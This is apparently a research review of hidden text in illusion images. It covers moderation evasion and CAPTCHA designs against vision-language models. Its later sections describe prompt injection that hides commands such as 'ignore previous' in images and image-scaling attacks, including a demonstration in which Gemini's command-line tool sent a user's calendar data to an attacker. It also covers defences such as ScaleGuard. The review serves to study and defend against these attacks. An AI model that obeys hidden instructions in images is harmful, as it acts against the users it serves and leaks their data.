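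The platform could also run the system only on pictures that users had reported. If one reported picture in 20 were an illusion image, about 27% of the system's flags would be correct, instead of 0.07%. But users would first have to notice the hidden message and object to it, which is unlikely in a group that shares such pictures as a joke. Moderators would also have to decide whether a vague shape was deliberate, a problem Cauberghs raises because people readily see meaningful patterns where nobody put them.

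*AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by the online antisemitism monitor CyberWell, notes that AI companies' policies often define harm broadly. A broad ban on hateful images would presumably cover a hidden symbol even if it did not mention hidden content, but a company can enforce the ban only if a person or a program finds the symbol. Qu and colleagues reported the weaknesses they found to the relevant platforms but do not describe any response. Their results apply to the versions they tested, and the companies may have changed their classifiers since.

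## Can hidden text tell people from machines?

Website owners could use the same gap to block bots. A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) is a task that a visitor must complete before opening an account or buying a ticket, such as typing distorted letters or clicking the photos that show traffic lights. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) lists three requirements for these tasks: software must be able to produce new ones cheaply, and they must be easy for people and hard for bots.

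A bot that fails most challenges can still be a problem, because its operator can cheaply run thousands of attempts. A bot that passes a share p of the challenges needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so one that passes 5% gets through about once in 20 tries. A low pass rate protects a site only if attempts are expensive for the operator or the site blocks visitors after a few failures.

Common CAPTCHAs no longer stop AI models. United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs Losing Ground to AI* describes a program that sends a screenshot of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 to a vision model and clicks the tiles the model picks, in two to three seconds. Website owners used to respond to such programs by switching to a new kind of puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* presents Halligan, a VLM-based solver for visual CAPTCHAs in general, which makes switching puzzles less reliable. Distorting ordinary letters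 makes them harder for both people and models to read. Illusion images looked like a better option because VLMs missed words that most people could read.

### How IllusionCAPTCHA works

Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, turned illusion images into a multiple-choice test. Their system makes each challenge in four steps:

1. It starts with a base image and an unrelated scene prompt, such as "huge forest". The base image shows either a short, familiar word such as *sun* or a well-known object, character or place, such as the Eiffel Tower.
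2. IllusionDiffusion, a public tool built on ControlNet, blends the two into 50 pictures with different random seeds, all at a conditioning strength of 1.5.
3. Software computes the cosine similarity between each picture and the base image, and keeps the picture with the lowest value.
4. The visitor sees this picture with four descriptions. One names the hidden content and another repeats the scene prompt. The other two describe the scene in more detail and leave out the hidden content.

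The third step is meant to select the picture that is hardest for bots. It may also favour pictures that are hard for people, since low similarity can mean that the hidden pattern is faint. The procedure does not check whether people can still read the selected picture.

The options are worded to trap language models, which tend to describe pictures in long sentences. One option describes the scene in elaborate detail, for example as a vast forest full of birds. The question asks for the "true and detailed" answer. Ding and colleagues intended this wording as a hint for people to look past the scene, and expected it to push models towards the longest description.

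### Results for models and people

The team tested GPT-4o and a Gemini model that the paper calls "Gemini 1.5 pro 2.0", a name that mixes two versions. Neither model identified the hidden content in any of 30 illusion images, with or without a prompt to reason step by step. Given the four options, both models always picked the scene description the team had predicted, even on a second attempt. Random guessing would have passed about a quarter of the challenges, so the options drew the models towards the scene description.

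The 0% on naming partly reflects strict scoring. For instance, an answer had to give the exact name of a bridge, not just "bridge". With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o made out the shape of a hidden character but could not name it. Zero successes in 30 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, which would be high enough for a bot to get through by retrying.

Of the 23 people in the user study, 20 (86.95%) passed on the first attempt, two (8.69%) on the second, and one (4.34%) needed more than three. The 95% interval for the first-attempt rate runs from about 68% to 95%. The study supports the claim that most people can pass, but it is too small to show whether one visitor in 20 or one in three would fail the first challenge.

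People did much worse on existing CAPTCHAs in the team's earlier study, which also had 23 participants. Only seven passed the image-based type at the first attempt, and five passed the type that requires reasoning. The difference is too large to be explained by the sample size, but the study's format may explain part of it. Participants solved CAPTCHAs that the team had copied from websites into a questionnaire, with a one-minute limit. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of motion-based CAPTCHAs, cites a much higher human pass rate of 93.3% for Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 20 existing types.

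Most failures on IllusionCAPTCHA came from people who recognised a television character but did not know its name. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that age and culture affect the results, and propose using everyday subjects such as fruit and landscapes. These would be easier for people to name, but also easier for a program.

### The options give away the answer

A bot may not need to look at the picture, because three of the four descriptions concern the same scene and the correct one does not. If the options are "a huge forest", "a vast forest filled with birds", "tall trees in the morning mist" and "an apple", a program that knows the format can choose the apple because it is the odd one out. The published tests do not include this attack, but any current language model could carry it out.

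The site could fix this by offering four plausible hidden objects, such as an apple, a bell, a hat and a teapot. Visitors would then have to use the picture, although a blind guess would still pass 25% of the time. Having them type the answer would make guessing much less useful, but people who don't know a character's name would again have trouble answering.

### Would processing the picture defeat it?

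Ding and colleagues gave the models only the original pictures, so the evidence for most attacks comes from other image sets. They assumed an attacker who works through the website's normal interface, but such an attacker can still take a screenshot and blur or shrink it.

| Attack | Tried on IllusionCAPTCHA? | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question or step-by-step prompt | Yes | None of 30 images solved by either model |
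| Second attempt by the same model | Yes | Models chose the scene again |
| Choosing the odd option out | No | Inference from the design |
| Blurring the picture | No | GPT-4o named 84% of hidden animals in *Illusory VQA* |
| Several filtered copies (SMSP) | No | 80.2% of words in FreqBlind |
| Trained recovery network (ControlTrace) | No | 75.1% of words and 65.6% of shapes in FreqBlind |

The blurring result is especially relevant because GPT-4o is one of the two models that scored zero on IllusionCAPTCHA. The test by Rostamkhani and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a list of answers, with more options than IllusionCAPTCHA's four.

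FreqBlind, the test set Liu and colleagues built, is probably the closest match to IllusionCAPTCHA's pictures. The code for IllusionDiffusion on Hugging Face loads Realistic Vision V5.1 and QR Code Monster, the generator and control network used to make FreqBlind. The percentages in the table are for a conditioning strength of 1.5, which IllusionCAPTCHA also uses. But IllusionDiffusion also enlarges and refines its pictures, and the public code may differ from the version Ding and colleagues used. Keeping the least similar of 50 candidates probably makes the CAPTCHA harder, while the list of options makes it easier. None of these differences seems likely to fully protect the CAPTCHA from blurring.

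The public generator also helps anyone who wants to train a solver. Chong warns that models can learn any task for which people can produce labelled examples in bulk. An attacker could use IllusionDiffusion to make as many training pictures as a network like ControlTrace needs, and would know every answer because they chose the hidden content.

If a site shows the same picture again after a wrong answer, a program that tries several versions of the picture can submit the answer from a different version. For words in FreqBlind at a strength of 1.5, the most common of seven answers was right in 17.1% of cases, but at least one of the seven was right in 44.1%. Any-view scoring overstates how well most systems perform, but it fairly measures a bot that can keep trying on the same picture. A site can prevent such retries by changing the picture after every failure.

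Requiring several correct answers in a row stops a program that guesses blindly much better than it stops one that can read the pictures. If each answer is independently right with probability p, a visitor passes all k challenges with probability pᵏ.

| Visitor | One challenge (%) | Two in a row (%) | Three in a row (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among four options | 25.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Program that reads 80.2% | 80.2 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
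| People, at the rate in the user study | 87.0 | 75.6 | 65.7 |

People who pass one challenge are probably more likely to pass the next, so fewer than a third would fail the set of three. But the program would still pass about half the time.

Computing time also favours the attacker. The site has to generate 50 pictures for each challenge, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SMSP needed less than 0.4 seconds per answer in Liu and colleagues' timing test. Assuming five seconds per picture, one challenge would take the site more than four minutes of processor time. The site could prepare pictures in advance and reuse them, but bot operators could then collect the answers.

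*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy, retries, speed and cost of seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA. The models reliably solved tasks that relied mainly on recognition and needed little interaction, at about the speed and cost of a person. They had more trouble locating things precisely, reasoning about space in several steps and following changes between frames. Blurring the illusion image with a program turns IllusionCAPTCHA into a recognition task with a single click. Yuekang Li, one of its designers, expects AI to get better at such tests, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Generated Optical Illusion Test Could Replace CAPTCHAs* (2025).

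### Newer tests that hide text in symbols or motion

Two designs from 2026 hide text in different ways. Chong builds large letters out of typed symbols, a style known as ASCII art. None of the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly read any of 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters. Some models' answers were partly right, with Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the image version averaging 55.48% similarity to the correct strings. Software makes each challenge in only 0.011 seconds, so this design avoids IllusionCAPTCHA's slow generation. But shrinking a picture of ASCII art would merge the symbols into solid strokes, much as it does with the typed-symbol textures in IlluChar, and Chong did not test this.

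Zhang and colleagues hide text in movement. Each of their 600 challenges is a three-second video of moving dots with six possible answers. In 200 of them, the dots inside a four-character string drift one way and the background dots drift another, so a still frame shows little more than an even field of dots. The other videos hide rotating objects or human movements. Thirty people averaged 99.6% accuracy. Ten models that controlled a browser through the tool Browser Use averaged between 13.8% and 16.8%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 20.8% with its own computer controls.

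When the team removed the moving background, seven of the ten models recognised at least 96% of the strings. As with illusion images, the models could read the text but could not separate it from its surroundings. A program might separate it by comparing consecutive frames and colouring each region by its direction of movement, which would produce a still picture of the letters. The team tested agents that worked from screenshots and models that received ten frames per second, but gave neither such a program. The motion CAPTCHA is therefore open to the same objection as IllusionCAPTCHA, despite the near-chance scores.

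### Visitors with low vision

A blind visitor cannot solve a hidden-picture challenge, and a text description for a screen reader would reveal the answer. The effect on people with low vision is harder to predict, and blur alone may even help them. A picture 10 centimetres wide spans about 11 degrees from half a metre away. At that size, a four-letter word has roughly 1 cycle per degree, and a texture of 100 cycles per image has about 9. Someone with a tenth of normal acuity can resolve about 5 or 6 cycles per degree, which is enough to see the word but not the texture.

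Many eye conditions make faint differences in brightness harder to see, and hidden letters often consist almost entirely of such differences. A screen magnifier could make the word even harder to read by enlarging the texture and showing only part of the word at a time. The IllusionCAPTCHA study reports no results for people with low vision, so its 86.95% figure should not be applied to them.

Sites often offer an audio CAPTCHA instead, but the existing ones work poorly. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them with 63 people, 36 of whom had visual impairments. On average, people passed 61.90% of the time at the first attempt. Google's version was harder for people, who passed it 23.33% of the time, than for AI solvers, which passed it 70 to 97% of the time.

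The team, which includes four of IllusionCAPTCHA's designers, built an alternative from sine-wave speech, a distortion that reduces a voice to a few changing tones. The listener first hears a clear recording and then picks the distorted clip with the same words. All participants passed on the first attempt, while the five AI models tested solved none of the 30 challenges. Without the clear recording, no participant passed in the first two attempts, and 96.67% needed more than three.

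A challenge can be insecure even when AI models score 0% on it. The finished design randomly lowers the quality of the distorted clips. Without that step, the AI models still scored zero, but a simple program that compared only the clips' loudness solved every challenge. Adding the step reduced that program's score to zero. The team did not test models trained on sine-wave speech; such training would be the audio equivalent of training a recovery network on illusion images.

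## Can attackers also use text that the model reads and people miss?

Yes, but for a different purpose. Someone who hides a slur from moderation software wants people to read it, whereas an attacker who uses the forward reading gap wants the model to read the text and people to overlook it. The usual aim is prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a picture. A VLM may follow the instruction as if its user had given it.

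| | Reverse reading gap | Forward reading gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the text | People | The model |
| Whom the attacker addresses | Viewers of the picture | A model working for someone else |
| What a successful attack achieves | A banned message reaches its audience | The model acts on an instruction its user never noticed |
| Which check fails | Automated moderation | The user's own look at the picture |

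Some of these attacks need no special processing. Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, blended written instructions into ordinary photographs so that people would be unlikely to notice them. Their best version changed GPT-4-turbo's output as intended in up to 64% of cases.

### Why an illusion image is a poor carrier

Full-size illusion images are poorly suited to this attack because models miss nearly all of the text hidden in scenes, while people can find it by squinting. Text that a model doesn't report could in principle still influence it. But the probes of Qwen's encoder recovered little information about which characters a picture contained, and an instruction depends on its exact words.

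Shrinking the picture changes this, because the model may then read the text while the user still sees the full-size version. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, appear to be the only researchers so far to test whether illusion images can carry instructions. They used QR Code Monster to hide short commands, such as "ignore previous", in densely textured scenes like a coral reef or a basket of coffee beans. They also trained the control network further on pictures whose text Qwen2.5-VL missed at 512 by 512 pixels but read at 64 by 64.

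The team then gave 300 test pictures to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. Another model judged from the description alone whether it contained the hidden command. Let b(r, i) be 1 if the model read the command in picture i at a width of r pixels, and 0 if it did not. The success rate over N pictures is

S(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − b(512, i)) · b(r, i)

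so a picture counts only if the model missed the command at full size and read it in the smaller copy.

| Width of the smaller copy | Average success (%) | Individual models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75 | 54.33 to 62.67 |
| 128 pixels | 17.68 | 7.0 to 30.7 |
| 224 pixels | 6.85 | 10.7 at most |
| 336 pixels | 5.60 | 10.7 at most |

The steep drop after 64 pixels may partly reflect the training, which rewarded pictures that became readable at exactly that size. A generator trained for 224 pixels might do better at that size, but Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

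The success rates probably overstate how often a model received the complete command. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 70 pictures, 61.4% of the attacks succeeded when partial matches counted, but only 15.7% succeeded when the judge required an exact match. The study also included no human viewers. Its final pictures used a conditioning strength of 1.5, and Li and colleagues saw unnatural artefacts above 1.4 with the untrained version of the same network. Some users might therefore notice something wrong with the pictures.

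A small copy also has little room for text. At 64 pixels wide, it can fit about ten letters on a line, which is enough for a two-word command on two lines. An instruction that includes a web or email address would soon run out of space.

### How small do current systems make a picture?

HC-Bench words became readable at 32 to 128 pixels. Current systems normally give their models much larger pictures, according to developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Vision*) and Google (*Media resolution*).

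| System and setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | The original size; the system rejects square images more than about 5,500 pixels across |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | At most 512 by 512 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | At most 2,576 pixels on the longer side |
| Earlier Claude models | At most 1,568 pixels on the longer side |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default for images | About 1,120 tokens |
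| Gemini 3 and 4, default for video | About 70 tokens per frame |

Google gives its limits in tokens, which makes them harder to compare. One token covers 28 by 28 pixels in Claude, and OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32. If Gemini's tokens cover a similar area, 1,120 tokens correspond to a square picture roughly 1,000 pixels across, and 70 tokens to one about 250 pixels across. Video frames would then come closest to HC-Bench's readable range, but would still be about twice its upper limit.

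None of these standard settings would shrink an ordinary illusion image enough to reveal the word reliably. Uploading a larger picture wouldn't help the attacker, because the word keeps the same number of cycles per image. Even after Claude's software shrinks the picture to 1,568 pixels, the copy can contain up to 784 cycles, so plenty of texture remains to hide the word. The attacker could upload a tiny picture, but people would probably read the word too.

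A web agent, a model that operates a browser for its user, could be an exception because such agents often work from screenshots. If a page displays an illusion image as a thumbnail 64 pixels wide, the agent may receive it at about that size and be able to read the hidden word. A person looking at the page could probably read it too, but there may be nobody watching while the agent works.

### Text that appears only in the downscaled copy

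A different kind of attack works with much milder shrinking. The user sees a harmless picture at full size, but an instruction appears in the smaller copy that software makes for the model. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack against several widely used products in August 2025 (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*).

Whereas an illusion image hides its words in coarse shapes, an image-scaling attack uses very fine detail and takes advantage of imperfect shrinking. Suppose that software reduces a picture from 2,000 to 500 pixels across by keeping every fourth pixel. A wave with f cycles across the original, where f is between 250 and 750, then looks like a wave with

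f′ = |f − 500|

cycles across the copy. Detail at 490 cycles, which is hard to see at a normal viewing distance, becomes a coarse pattern of 10 cycles. This effect is called aliasing. Better software averages neighbouring pixels before it discards any, but common methods give some pixels more weight than others, and attackers can exploit the difference. The resulting copy can still be large enough for whole sentences.

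Trail of Bits showed that the attack worked on these products:

- Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and programming interface
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent service

The most serious demonstration used Gemini's command-line tool with Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications. A user uploaded a picture, and the instruction in the downscaled copy led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool did not show the user the downscaled copy, and it was set to run every Zapier action without asking the user for approval. Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size picture, in which the instruction was not visible.

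Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of downscaling images. If a system has to transform an image, it should show the user exactly what the model receives, even in a command-line tool. The firm considers the strongest defence to be a more general rule that text in an image should not trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. It advises against just looking for the safest resizing method, because attackers can adapt to many such methods.

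Some current systems offer something close to the first recommendation. GPT-6 Astra's default setting keeps nearly all pictures at their original size and rejects those that are too large. Claude's software shrinks oversized pictures by default, but developers can set it to reject them instead.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) carried out the attack with an automated system that repeatedly adjusted the picture based on the target model's answers. They report a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt.

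Better resizing would not remove the text from an illusion image. When Zhao and colleagues resized images by averaging pixels over an area, the success rate was 67%, compared with 68% without that method. A median filter, JPEG compression and a light blur made no meaningful difference either. The blur had a standard deviation of one pixel, which on a picture 512 pixels wide halves the amplitude of detail that repeats about 96 cycles across its width. A hidden word consists of much lower frequencies, so the blur barely changes it.

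### From reading an instruction to following it

A model may read an instruction without following it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested this using pictures of a tiger with written instructions on them, such as not to describe the image. All the models could read the text, but only the larger ones, including LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, could follow it correctly. More capable models may therefore be more exposed to this kind of attack.

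Zhao and colleagues also tested two web agents. Each agent worked on a page with an illusion image, ordinary controls and ten of the attacker's controls. The team recorded whether the agent repeated the hidden command and whether it did something the attacker wanted, such as clicking one of the attacker's controls.

| Outcome | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline → new method (%) | GPT-4o, baseline → new method (%) |
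|---|---|---|
| Repeated the hidden command | 37.33 → 67.67 | 12.67 → 30.33 |
| Took an action the attacker wanted | 2.33 → 4.00 | 1.67 → 3.67 |

If each rate is based on the study's 300 test cases, Gemini's harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 and GPT-4o's from 5 to 11. Differences this small could be due to chance. Gemini acted on about 6% of the commands it repeated, both in the baseline and with the new method. The new pictures therefore helped it read more commands, but there is no sign that they made it more likely to act on the commands it read.

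The test also made the attack easier than it would be in normal use, because the prompt told the agents to look for hidden text, identify it and use the page's controls to complete the task. An agent with an ordinary task, such as booking a hotel, would have less reason to do this.

It is also unclear why the agents found the commands so often. The page displayed each picture at its full width of 512 pixels, but if GPT-4o received the whole screen at OpenAI's high-detail setting, the picture would have shrunk to about 364 pixels wide. In the earlier test, a width of 336 pixels revealed few commands. The prompt may have made the agents search more carefully. The page may also have provided clues, since in one published example a control matched the hidden command.

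### Recovery steps create a new way in

Zoom-out, SMSP and ControlTrace make hidden text readable to a model, which an attacker needs if that text is an instruction. SMSP gives the model a clear version of a command it would otherwise have missed, and the prompt's claim that the picture hides text gives the model a reason to pay attention to the command.

No published study seems to have tested whether models follow commands recovered by SMSP or ControlTrace, so this risk is inferred from different attacks. Zhao and colleagues showed that shrinking makes hidden commands readable, and Trail of Bits showed that text revealed by image processing can lead to real actions. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a conference talk summary, warns that other preprocessing steps, such as audio transformations and dithering (imitating shades of colour with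 patterns of dots), can also carry injected prompts.

Moderation systems would be an obvious target because they process pictures from strangers. An attacker could submit a picture containing a hidden command to approve it. The model would probably miss the command unless the system included a step to recover hidden text, in which case the model might read the command and follow it.

The risk depends on whether a language model reads the recovered text. In Adaptive View Retrieval, none does, so there is no language model for a written command to instruct. With ControlTrace, the risk arises only if a VLM reads the network's drawing.

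A safer system would treat recovered text as untrusted, like text from an unknown website. The model that reads it should have no tools and no access to private data, and should return only a transcript. Ordinary software could compare the transcript with a list of banned words. If an assistant needs the transcript to answer a question, it should receive the transcript as a quotation from the picture, and any sensitive action should still require the user's approval. A VLM that shrinks pictures with its own tools needs the same protection, but the separation is harder because the same model reads the text and can act.

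Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, a system that detects suspicious pictures before they reach the main model. It has a model read each picture at 512 pixels and in nine smaller copies, then rejects the picture if text that was missing at full size appears consistently in the copies. On 70 attack pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 to 17. When the team let the attacker adapt to the detector, it still reduced successes from 17 to 6 on a set of 40.

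ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 comparison pictures without hidden text, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, or 40,000 wrongly rejected pictures per million uploads. The detector also has a model read each upload ten times, which exposes that model to any hidden command, so it needs to be isolated too.
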